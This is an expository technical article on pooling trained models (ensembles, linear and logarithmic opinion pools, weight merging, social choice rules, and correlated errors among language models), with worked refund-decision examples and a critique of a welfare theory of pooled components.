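# Ensembles, weight averaging and model merging as ways of pooling several trained models

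## What does it mean to treat several trained models as one committee?

Pooling, in machine learning, means making one working system out of several trained models. A group of classifiers often makes fewer mistakes than any one of them, and a company that owns one language model good at code and another good at law may want both skills while running only one model. Many trained models are available to pool. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to fuse language models, puts the number of models on the public repository Hugging Face at more than two million in June 2026.

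A pooled system resembles a committee, in which several members each favour some option and a rule combines their preferences into one decision. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, in what is now social choice theory. The comparison only requires each component (each trained model in the pool) to score the options in some way. Unlike committee members, the components need not have aims of their own, and training them separately does not make them agents.

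### Policies, logits and reference models

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each option in each situation. For example, a language model that handles refund requests for a shop might pay, offer a voucher, or refuse. If a customer has a torn coat and a valid receipt, the model's policy might be 67% pay, 24% voucher, and 9% refuse. When a language model writes text, the options are tokens (words or pieces of words), which it picks one after another.

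To produce those percentages, the network first gives each option a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives the percentages above. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the percentages unchanged.

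Developers seldom train a language model from scratch for each job. Instead, they fine-tune an existing one, the reference model, by training it a little further on examples or rewards. If two teams fine-tune copies of the same reference model, one for generosity and the other for thrift, the parameters of the two resulting networks may still lie close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, regard this shared starting point as the most important condition for combining parameters without ruining the result.

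Fine-tuning with rewards commonly includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over all options, weighted by the new probabilities. If the reference model pays half the time and refuses half the time, and the fine-tuned model pays 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters.

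### Five places where pooling can happen

- Pooling outputs combines the components' probabilities, logits or votes, with every component running side by side as an ensemble. It happens each time the system answers.
- Pooling weights combines the parameters of several networks into one network by arithmetic, the simplest case being a plain average. It happens once, after training, and only the merged network runs afterwards.
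- Routing leaves the components as they are and chooses, for each input, which of them will handle it. The choice happens at the moment of use, so all the components have to stay available.
- Joint training across clients, or federated learning, combines the updates that several parties (hospitals, say) compute on their own data without handing the data over. It happens repeatedly during training, as a server averages the updates and sends the new model back.
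- Distillation combines the outputs of one or more teacher models into training material for a student. It happens while the student is learning, and the student then runs alone.

Cai and colleagues use the word "fusion" only for methods whose product can run without the original models, which includes merging and distillation but excludes ensembles and routers. The distinction is useful to anyone worried about a bad component, because an engineer can switch off one member of an ensemble but can't do the same in a merged network, which has no separate members.

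### Rules for a committee

Suppose a committee of three members must settle a complaint by choosing one of four remedies. The table shows how much each member would gain from each remedy, compared with the committee reaching no decision.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 1 |
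| Repair | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| Exchange | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule maximises the weighted sum of the members' utilities, and with equal weights it picks the refund. The egalitarian rule looks only at the worst-off member and picks the exchange. Nash bargaining maximises the weighted product of the gains, and so picks the repair: a product punishes any option that leaves somebody near zero, though less absolutely than the egalitarian rule does. (If the committee may randomise, it can do better by the Nash rule. A lottery with a 40% chance of the voucher and a 60% chance of the refund gives expected gains of 5.4, 3 and 6, whose product is 97.2.)

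These rules all belong to the family of power means. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, write the welfare of M parties with positive values v₁, …, v_M as ((v₁^α + … + v_M^α)/M)^(1/α). Setting α to 1 gives the utilitarian average. As α falls towards 0, the formula tends to the geometric mean, which is the Nash objective, and as α tends to minus infinity, it tends to the smallest value. Choosing between the rules amounts to choosing how much weight to give one party's low value.

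Majority vote ignores the sizes of the gains. The voucher beats every rival by two votes to one, although member 3 gets nothing from it. With only two options, majority rule is equivalent to counting each vote as +1 or −1 and taking the sign of the total, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that every option loses to some other. A dictatorship follows one member fixed in advance. Random dictatorship draws the member by lot, which here gives the voucher two times in three and the refund one time in three. Averaging the components' probabilities (the linear pool) is equivalent to random dictatorship, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) note in passing in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*.

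If we double all of member 2's numbers, the utilitarian choice moves from the refund to the voucher and the egalitarian choice moves from the exchange to the repair, while the other rules give the same result as before. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain why this is a problem for trained models. A policy that is optimal for some reward function is also optimal for twice that reward, so watching a model act, however long, does not reveal the scale of its reward. They conclude that rules whose results don't change under rescaling are strongly preferable, and they base their own on rankings.

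Rescaling a member's gains doesn't change the result of Nash bargaining, but moving the zero point can. Adding 10 to each of member 3's gains, as though a breakdown of talks were worse for that member than first assumed, makes the voucher the winner by product. Zhong and colleagues likewise warn that their own guarantees hold only for one fixed choice of zero.

### Three senses of "goal"

Whether a pooled model keeps its components' goals depends on what "goal" means, and the word has at least three usable senses.

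One is a behavioural tendency, which we can measure by giving the shop's model a thousand test requests and counting how often it pays. This requires no theory of how the network works inside, but the count covers only situations like those in the test.

A goal can also be a reward function for which the policy is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what fine-tuning by reward aims at. With no penalty for straying from the reference model, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

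π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the reference model, r the reward, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula also runs backwards. Anyone who has the two policies and knows β can take β · log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) and recover the reward up to an added constant; without β, its scale is unknown once more. The recovered reward need not be the one that the developers wrote down, since real training often stops short of the optimum.

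The remaining sense of preference comes directly from a model's probabilities. Lee and colleagues treat the logarithm of a model's probability for an outcome as its utility for that outcome, because training a network to predict text already maximises log-probabilities. On this reading, every language model has preferences, even one that has not been fine-tuned. Habits inherited from the training text also count as preferences. If the reference model offers vouchers 80% of the time because its training text was full of them, the fine-tuned model "prefers" vouchers by its log-probabilities even when fine-tuning rewards all three options equally.

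A single merge is enough to distinguish the senses of "committee". Suppose the reference model gives equal logits to the outputs "pay", "voucher" and "refuse". Two fine-tuned components differ only in their final layer, which computes the logits as weighted sums of features. Averaging their weights then gives exactly the average of their logits.

| | Pay | Voucher | Refuse | Share of requests paid |
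|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of component 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 71% |
| Logits of component 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 73% |
| Logits of the merged model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 84% |

The merge preserved component 1's behaviour in the test, but not its reward or its preferences. A tester who counts refunds will report that the merge kept component 1's goal, and even strengthened it. But component 1 ranked the voucher above refusal, and the merged model reverses that order. With β at 1, component 1 was optimal for rewards of 3 for a refund, 2 for a voucher and 0 for refusal, while the merged model is optimal for 3, 0 and 1. If the shop runs out of cash and can't give refunds, component 1 would offer the voucher 88% of the time, whereas the merged model would refuse 73% of the time.

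### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about aims

Two components can answer the same refund request differently because they classify the receipt differently or because they were trained for different goals. If a developer trains five copies of a network on five random samples of past cases, all to pay exactly when the receipt is genuine, any disagreement between the copies is about whether the receipt is genuine. If another developer trains one component to keep customers and a second to cut costs, both may classify the receipt correctly and still choose differently.

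A respectable argument for pooling the five copies goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven produce one 92% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, pooling lowers accuracy. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

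The weak premise is that the models err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another can still err together, because shared evidence and shared habits of thought push them the same way. Copies of one network share an architecture, much of their data and often a reference model. If all the copies fail on the same receipts, a majority vote of eleven is right only as often as one copy alone. Shared errors limit how much pooling helps the first developer, but the argument for pooling still applies to the case.

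With the customer-keeping and cost-cutting components it does not apply. Condorcet's theorem is about decisions that are correct or incorrect by some standard outside the vote, and in a conflict of aims there may be no such standard. An example from Zhong and colleagues shows what goes wrong when a developer pools anyway. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Mix everybody's pairwise comparisons together and each contest ends in a tie, so a single reward model fitted to the mixture cannot identify B as the compromise, and chance may settle on A or C and leave one half with nothing. More data will not break the tie, because the votes were never noisy measurements of one quantity. Keep the two halves apart and both the Nash and the egalitarian rule choose B. (The utilitarian rule remains indifferent, since every option averages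 ½.)

The designer's intentions might supply the missing standard, if each component's reward is a noisy copy of the one the designer had in mind. Earlier work by Noothigattu and colleagues makes a similar assumption, and Alamdari and colleagues contrast it with their own setting, where members' goals really do differ. The assumption is plausible for reward models trained on several annotators' ratings of, say, grammatical correctness, but it fails for the cost-cutter, whose reward is not a noisy measurement of customer satisfaction. Adding ten more cost-cutters would push the pooled system further towards cutting costs without cancelling any errors.

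A developer can test whether the components disagree about facts or about goals by telling each one whether the receipt is genuine and running the requests again. Components that differed only about receipts should now largely agree, while one that favors keeping customers and one that favors cutting costs will still choose differently. Refund rates alone are not enough to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

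## Which pooling rule does an ensemble of predictors use?

An ensemble can combine its predictors' outputs in three common ways: average their probabilities, average their logits before applying softmax, or count how many predictors rank each option first. All three are called "ensembling", but they can produce different answers from the same predictors.

Averaging probabilities is the linear pool by definition. Averaging logits takes a little more work to identify. A component's logit for option x equals ln p(x) plus a constant (the logarithm of the softmax total) that is the same for every option. The weighted average of the logits is then the weighted average of the ln p(x) plus another constant, which softmax ignores. Exponentiating turns the sum of logarithms into a product:

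q(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z,

where the weights sum to one and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the logarithmic pool, and Lee and colleagues point out that the match is exact for any network that adds up logits and ends in softmax. If the engineer adds the logits without dividing by the number of components, the weights sum to n and the result is more extreme. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call that version multiplicative pooling.

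A plurality vote counts each component's first choice and ignores its confidence. If three components give a receipt a 49% probability of being genuine and two give it 95%, the vote is three to two for "forged". The linear pool gives "genuine" a probability of 67%, and the logarithmic pool gives it 76%.

### Two averages from one divergence

Both pools give the single distribution q that is closest to all the components. They differ only in whether q is the first or second argument of the KL divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

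The linear pool, p̄ = Σ wᵢ pᵢ, is the distribution q that minimises Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, q), where the components are the first arguments of the divergence. Expanding the logarithm gives one term that depends only on the pᵢ and a second term, −Σ p̄(x) ln q(x), which equals KL(p̄, q) plus a constant. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its arguments are equal, so the best q is p̄.

If q is instead the first argument, the quantity to minimise is Σ wᵢ KL(q, pᵢ). Because the weights sum to one, this equals Σ q(x) [ln q(x) − Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ(x)]. The inner sum is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean, which is the logarithmic pool times its normalising constant Z. The expression therefore equals KL(q, logarithmic pool) − ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the best q is the logarithmic pool. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses the same asymmetry to construct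 a scoring system under which each pool is optimal.

The first problem weights the penalty by each component's probabilities, so q does badly if it gives little probability to any outcome that is likely under some component. The second weights it by q's probabilities, so q does badly if it puts probability where some component has almost none. *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections* (Ortega, 2024) therefore describes the two minimisations as OR and AND operations on distributions, respectively. The same choice comes up again when a student model learns to match several teachers.

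### The option that neither model favours

Take two components of the shop's refund system that disagree almost completely.

| | Pay | Voucher | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.90 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Logits added, not averaged | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the logarithmic pool, "pay" and "refuse" each have a geometric mean of √(0.90 × 0.0001), or about 0.0095, and the voucher has 0.0999. Dividing each by their total, 0.119, gives the voucher 84%, although each model gives it only 10%. If we counted only first choices, paying and refusing would tie and the voucher would get no votes.

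The cause is the 0.0001. If it is raised to 0.01 in both models and the voucher's probability is lowered to compensate, the linear pool hardly changes, but the voucher's share of the logarithmic pool falls from 84% to 32%. In a logarithmic pool, a drop from 1% to 0.01% matters as much as a drop from 100% to 1%, so a component can nearly veto an option by giving it a tiny probability. This effect weakens as more components are added. With two equally weighted components, dividing one component's probability by 100 divides the geometric mean by 10, but with ten it divides the mean by only about 1.6.

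If one component gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, however many components there are. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this the 0/1 forcing property and say it can cause deadlock when one source rules out an option that another is certain of. They suggest keeping probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a neural ensemble avoids deadlock in principle, but the size of its smallest probabilities still matters a great deal. Applying the 0.001 floor to the refund models would cut the voucher's share to 62%. Few developers check whether a network's one-in-ten-thousand estimates are reliable enough to justify that much influence.

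Whether the voucher is a sensible answer depends on why the models disagree. Suppose the three options were depots where a lost parcel might be, and one model had been given scans that ruled out the third depot while the other had been given van records that ruled out the first. Only the middle depot would fit both sets of evidence, and the logarithmic pool would be right to pick it. But if one of the models is broken, the parcel is probably at the first or third depot, and the linear pool is the safer choice. Allard and colleagues think geologists are usually combining partial information about one object, as in the first case. In their simulations the logarithmic pool predicted best and the linear pool worst. Their test cases were two standard models of rock structure, so the ranking need not carry over to classifiers trained on the same data.

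### What each pool preserves

Since the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have compared pooling rules by the properties they satisfy. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, check both families for properties including the following. The answers leave aside dictatorships.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| The pooled probability of an event depends only on the components' probabilities for that event (marginalisation) | Yes | No |
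| Pooling and Bayesian updating give the same result in either order | No | Yes |
| If the components agree on everything, the pool agrees with them | Yes | Yes |
| If the components agree on one event, the pool agrees with them about it | Yes | No |
| Events that every component treats as independent stay independent | No | No |

Marginalisation nearly settles the choice of pooling rule by itself. Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved around 1980 that with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy it while also preserving unanimity; Dietrich and List set out the theorem. The logarithmic pool fails because of its rescaling step, which makes the result depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One puts heavy rain at 1/6 and light rain at 1/3, and the other reverses these.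 Pooling the three outcomes logarithmically raises the chance of no rain to 51.5%, while pooling just "rain" and "no rain" leaves it at 50%.

In exchange, the logarithmic pool commutes with updating, meaning that it gives the same result whether the models are pooled before or after an update. Suppose the shop's till is empty, so the software deletes "pay" and rescales what remains. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives the voucher 18% if the software averages before deleting "pay" and 55% if it averages afterwards. The logarithmic pool gives 91% in either order. Before rescaling, an update multiplies every model's probability for an option by the same factor, and because the weights sum to one, the geometric mean is multiplied by that factor too. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, no other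 formula commutes with updating. Genest, McConway and Schervish later characterised all the pooling formulas that do. Some of these let the weights vary with the models' opinions, and Dietrich and List do not find the extra axioms that exclude them compelling.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a pool should always commute. If one of two equally trusted forecasters thought a race result likely and the other thought it unlikely, the one who thought it likely should get more weight once the result is known. Raiffa proved that the linear pool does this when pooling comes before updating, because each component's weight shifts in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. In the shop, model 1 gave only 10% to the options other than "pay", so its weight drops from a half to 9%, which explains the 18%. This is a good defence of the linear pool when the components are forecasting, but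 a poor one in the shop, because an empty till is no evidence that model 1 judges refunds badly.

Both problems arise in language models, because they write one token at a time. A random dictatorship over whole replies would pick one component at random and let it write the entire reply. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights in effect picks a new component at every token, so a reply can begin in one component's style and continue in another's. To reproduce the linear pool over whole replies, the software would have to change the weights after each token, as Raiffa's theorem prescribes. Averaging logits token by token does not reproduce the logarithmic pool over whole replies either, because marginalisation fails and the next token's probability depends on how the possible continuations are divided up.

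Even when all the predictors give the same probability, the pooled probability should sometimes differ from it. Dietrich and List imagine experts who start from a much lower shared estimate and each reach 90% from separate private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should exceed 90%. If two experts start from 50%, multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logits, so this example supports adding logits. When the experts share all their evidence, adding logits counts it more than once, and averaging is the better rule. Five networks trained on largely the same data are much closer to sharing all their evidence than to having separate evidence.

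Yes/no judgments are harder to pool than probabilities. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* proves that the same kinds of axioms that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes/no judgments. Majority voting avoids dictatorship only by violating one of the axioms.

### Why an ensemble beats its average member

None of these properties guarantees accuracy. The classic argument that majority voting improves accuracy is Condorcet's. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 for exactly two). Fifteen such voters would reach 95%, but both figures assume that the voters' errors are independent. If all fifteen instead give the same answer on half of the questions, still right 70% of the time, and err independently on the other half, the majority is right about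 82% of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise that above 85%.

For numerical predictions there is an exact identity that needs no independence. If the components predict fᵢ, their weighted average is f̄ and the truth is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)².

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from their mean prediction. (This follows from writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero.) If two models predict that a parcel will take 8 and 14 days and it takes 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 11 and their diversity is 9, so the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

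A similar result holds for the logarithmic pool when the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct option. By the pool's definition, its loss is the members' average loss plus ln Z, which is negative whenever the members differ. For the refund models, ln Z is −2.13. If the voucher was correct, each model has a loss of 2.30, as does the linear pool, while the logarithmic pool has a loss of only 0.17. If "pay" was correct, the linear pool does better, with a loss of 0.80 against the logarithmic pool's 2.53.

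The same quantity is a profit in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, which considers a forecaster who subcontracts to experts. The client pays the forecaster by a scoring rule, and the forecaster pays the experts by the same rule in proportion to their weights. The forecaster maximizes worst-case profit by using the pool that matches the scoring rule. For logarithmic scores, this is the logarithmic pool, and the profit is −ln Z for every outcome.

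Both identities compare the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still outperform the ensemble. For example, a majority vote of three independent voters who are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the first voter alone. Increasing diversity doesn't necessarily improve the ensemble either, since making one member worse also makes it different from the others.

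The gains from averaging can be real but modest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of the image model CLIP with different training settings and averaged their logits. The ensemble classified 81.19% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test, against 80.38% for the best single copy. On five tests with unfamiliar kinds of images, average accuracy rose from 47.83% to 50.77%. All the copies had the same starting model and training images, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. If the errors of n equally accurate, unbiased predictors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the expected squared error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. If ρ is 0.6, ten models reduce the error to 64% of a single model's, and even a thousand models leave it above 60%.

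### How often language models fail together

Errors can be correlated even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

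Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, which is a bigger problem for the jury argument. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. This overlap also makes it less reliable to use one model to grade another, since the grader marks their shared mistakes as correct.

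Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common, so random choice is a low baseline. And if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the "wrong" answer, which would produce the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting options by using a stricter baseline for each pair, based on how often the other models agree when they get the same question wrong. It also divides shared wrong answers by all the cases where at least one model fails. If two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, miss 10 of them together and give the same wrong answer on 6, the measure of Kim and colleagues is 60%, while this one is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The second figure also reflects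 how often one model is right when the other is wrong, which matters for an ensemble. For a majority vote, though, it makes little difference whether tempting options or shared training data cause the overlap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's weak result to correlated errors. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because giving weak models an equal vote can have the same effect even when errors are independent. Stronger evidence is that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

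At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent guessers facing four options would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer is therefore too strong. So is its conclusion that no unsupervised rule can recover the answer, because the failure of one equal-weight vote does not rule out every other rule. A logarithmic pool can even find a correct answer that all its components rank second, provided they disagree about what comes first, as the refund models did over the voucher. But when every component ranks the same wrong option first, that option also has the highest arithmetic mean, the highest geometric mean and all the votes.

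## Can pooling leave every component better off?

We can ask whether each component does better in the pool, by its own preferences, than it would alone, even when the components' aims conflict and there is no outside standard for which decision is correct. Lee and colleagues presented a theory built around this question at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

In their theory a component is simply a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, none of which has probability zero. Its welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Its welfare gap under a pool P is

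Δᵢ = Σ P(x) ln pᵢ(x) − Σ pᵢ(x) ln pᵢ(x).

The first sum is the component's expected welfare when the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its expected welfare when the component alone determines it. If the gap is positive, the component gains by joining. The gap is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

Take a new pair of refund models. Both usually pay, but they disagree about the second-best option.

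| | Pay | Voucher | Refuse | Welfare gap of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.010 | +0.07 |
| Linear pool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.66 |

Alone, model 1 has an expected welfare of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3999 × ln 0.3999 + 0.0001 × ln 0.0001, or −0.674. Under the logarithmic pool it has 0.979 × ln 0.6 + 0.0103 × (ln 0.3999 + ln 0.0001), or −0.605, so it gains 0.07 nats, and by symmetry so does model 2. Both gain because the logarithmic pool gives little probability to either model's second choice, which the other model rates at only 0.0001, and so puts nearly all of it on the option they both rank first. The linear pool gives each model's worst outcome a probability of about 0.2, which lowers each model's expected welfare to −2.33.

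### Two outcomes, three outcomes, and the linear pool

With only two outcomes, no pool of this kind can benefit everybody. Suppose component i pays with probability xᵢ and the pool pays with probability x. The welfare gap then simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

A component that pays more than half the time therefore gains only if the pool pays more often than it does. But the pool's odds are a weighted geometric mean of the components' odds, so x lies strictly between the lowest and the highest xᵢ. If one model pays 60% of the time and another 90%, their equal-weight logarithmic pool pays 79% of the time. The first model gains 0.08 nats and the second loses 0.25. If they pay 30% and 80% of the time, both lose. Lee and colleagues state the theorem for two components, but the argument works for any number. The component that pays most often loses if it pays more than half the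 time, and otherwise the one that pays least often loses.

The other proofs use an identity that splits the gap into three parts:

Δᵢ = H(pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P, pᵢ).

H is entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which measures how spread out a distribution is. In the worked example, the three terms give 0.674 − 0.115 − 0.490 ≈ 0.07, as before. A component can gain only if the pool's entropy is lower than that of the component's own policy by more than the KL divergence between them.

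A linear pool of different distributions can't leave every component better off. Its entropy is always higher than the components' average entropy, and the KL terms can only lower the total further. The weighted average of the gaps is therefore negative, so at least one component is worse off. An individual component may still gain if the others put more probability on its most probable outcome than it does.

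Lee and colleagues prove the positive result by constructing n components that give almost all their probability to the same outcome. Each component also gives a small probability ε to a private outcome of its own and only ε^(n+1) to each of the others' private outcomes. In an equal-weight logarithmic pool, the probability of each private outcome falls to about ε^n, so nearly all the probability moves to the shared outcome. Pooling removes almost all of each component's entropy, which was about ε ln(1/ε), and adds a KL penalty of order ε. When ε is small enough, the reduction in entropy exceeds the penalty. The construction works for any positive weights if ε is chosen to suit them. It uses n + 1 outcomes, but three are enough for any number of components because any extra components can be copies of the first two.

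### Components that cannot all gain

A logarithmic pool makes unanimous gains possible without guaranteeing them. The refund models of the previous section, one giving 90% to "pay" and the other 90% to "refuse", had a logarithmic pool that offered a voucher 84% of the time. By the log-probability measure each of them loses 2.35 nats. (The linear pool would cost them 4.10.)

Some groups of components cannot all gain, whatever weights the developer chooses. Lee and colleagues take n components and n outcomes, with each component giving probability 1 − ε to a different outcome and splitting the rest evenly. They show that the weighted sum of the gaps becomes negative as ε shrinks. A shorter argument rules out every pooling rule. Each component's welfare takes only two values, one for its most probable outcome and one for all the others, so it gains only if the pool gives that outcome a probability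 above 1 − ε. When ε is below a half, no distribution can do that for two outcomes at once.

A component that gives every outcome the same probability can't gain either, since it is indifferent between them. The logarithmic pool of another component with a uniform one is a flatter version of the first component's policy, which lowers that component's welfare.

Lee and colleagues conclude that slight variations on one policy cannot all gain from pooling. Each component is the same pool P with its probabilities multiplied by exp(ε·hᵢ(x)) and rescaled, where the weighted sum of the hᵢ is zero so that the components pool back to P. For small ε, a component's gap is roughly −ε times the covariance of hᵢ with ln P. The weighted sum of these covariances is also zero, so if one component gains at this order, another loses.

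That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem assumes that at least one covariance isn't zero. If all of them are zero, the sign depends on terms in ε². Suppose the pool is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and one component has the second probability about 10% higher and the third about 10% lower, while the other component has the reverse. The covariances vanish by symmetry, and both components gain about 0.00025 nats. The gain is tiny, but it remains positive as the two components get closer to identical.

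### Committees inside one network

Lee and colleagues also apply the theory in reverse, treating a single network as a pool of hidden subagents. But any policy P can be factored this way. For almost any other policy Q, the equal-weight logarithmic pool of Q and a third policy proportional to P²/Q is exactly P. Being able to factor a network's behaviour this way is therefore no evidence that the network contains subagents.

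Which components gain also depends on how we divide the pool. We can split a component into two parts that pool back to it without changing the overall pool. Even if the original component gains, one of its parts may lose, because we can make that part assign almost no probability to an outcome that the pool still sometimes chooses.

The paper applies this picture to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. Suppose a developer raises the weight of a benevolent component, "Luigi", but limits the pooled policy to a smaller change than the extra weight alone would cause. Then either an opposed component must gain weight or components that agree with Luigi must lose some. This is nearly true by arithmetic, and a developer who wants to improve a model's behaviour isn't usually trying to keep it from changing. A second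 theorem says that, to first order and for the same small KL budget, bringing out the opposed character and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Lee and colleagues present both results as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have located such characters in a trained model.

### Is a predicted probability a preference?

The theory's main assumption is that log-probability measures a component's preferences. To support it, Lee and colleagues appeal to the training objective and to active inference, a neuroscience theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true.

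The argument from training confuses two quantities. Training raises the log-probability that the network gives to text somebody else wrote, while the welfare gap measures the log-probability that it gives to outcomes the pool produces. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy learns to say "90% chance of rain" when it rains nine times in ten, but this gives the forecaster no reason to want rain. A network trained to maximise the log-probability of its own outputs would instead learn to produce its single most likely output every time.

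In the worked example, Model 1 could have gained without a partner by always paying. This would raise its expected welfare to ln 0.6, or −0.511, a gain of 0.16 nats and more than twice its gain from the pool. Any component that isn't uniform can gain by sharpening its own policy in this way. The benefit of joining comes from acting less randomly, which the theory doesn't allow a component to do by itself.

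A component's randomness may be part of its objective. If the component is the best policy for some reward, with a KL penalty of strength 1 and a uniform reference model, that reward is ln pᵢ plus a constant. But the objective then includes the penalty too, which changes the gap to −KL(P, pᵢ). This is never positive, so on this reading each component is already optimal for its own objective, and no pool can leave any of them better off.

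The welfare gap, like the logarithmic pool itself, depends heavily on very small probabilities. If we raise the 0.0001 in the two models to 0.001 and lower the 0.3999 to 0.399, each model's gain of 0.07 nats becomes a loss of 0.04.

The impossibility result for two outcomes depends on the same assumption. Lee and colleagues show that every model can gain, even with two outcomes, if welfare is separate from policy. For example, a model that usually refuses, but whose welfare is higher when it pays, benefits from being pooled with a model that usually pays.

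### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Economists usually start from utilities that are separate from the policy. In expected-utility theory, an agent ranks lotteries (probability mixtures of outcomes) by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent must rank lotteries this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms: it can compare any two lotteries, its rankings are transitive, small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and its preferences satisfy an independence condition that will matter below.

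Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. The indifference condition means that the group's expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. All of these are linear in the probabilities, so the dependence must be linear as well. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be positive. The theorem does not establish what the weights should be.

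Lee and colleagues use the same sum, with log-probabilities as the utilities, but apply softmax to it, which produces the logarithmic pool. A Harsanyi group would instead choose the outcome with the highest sum. In the worked example, the group would always pay, and each model would gain 0.16 nats instead of 0.07.

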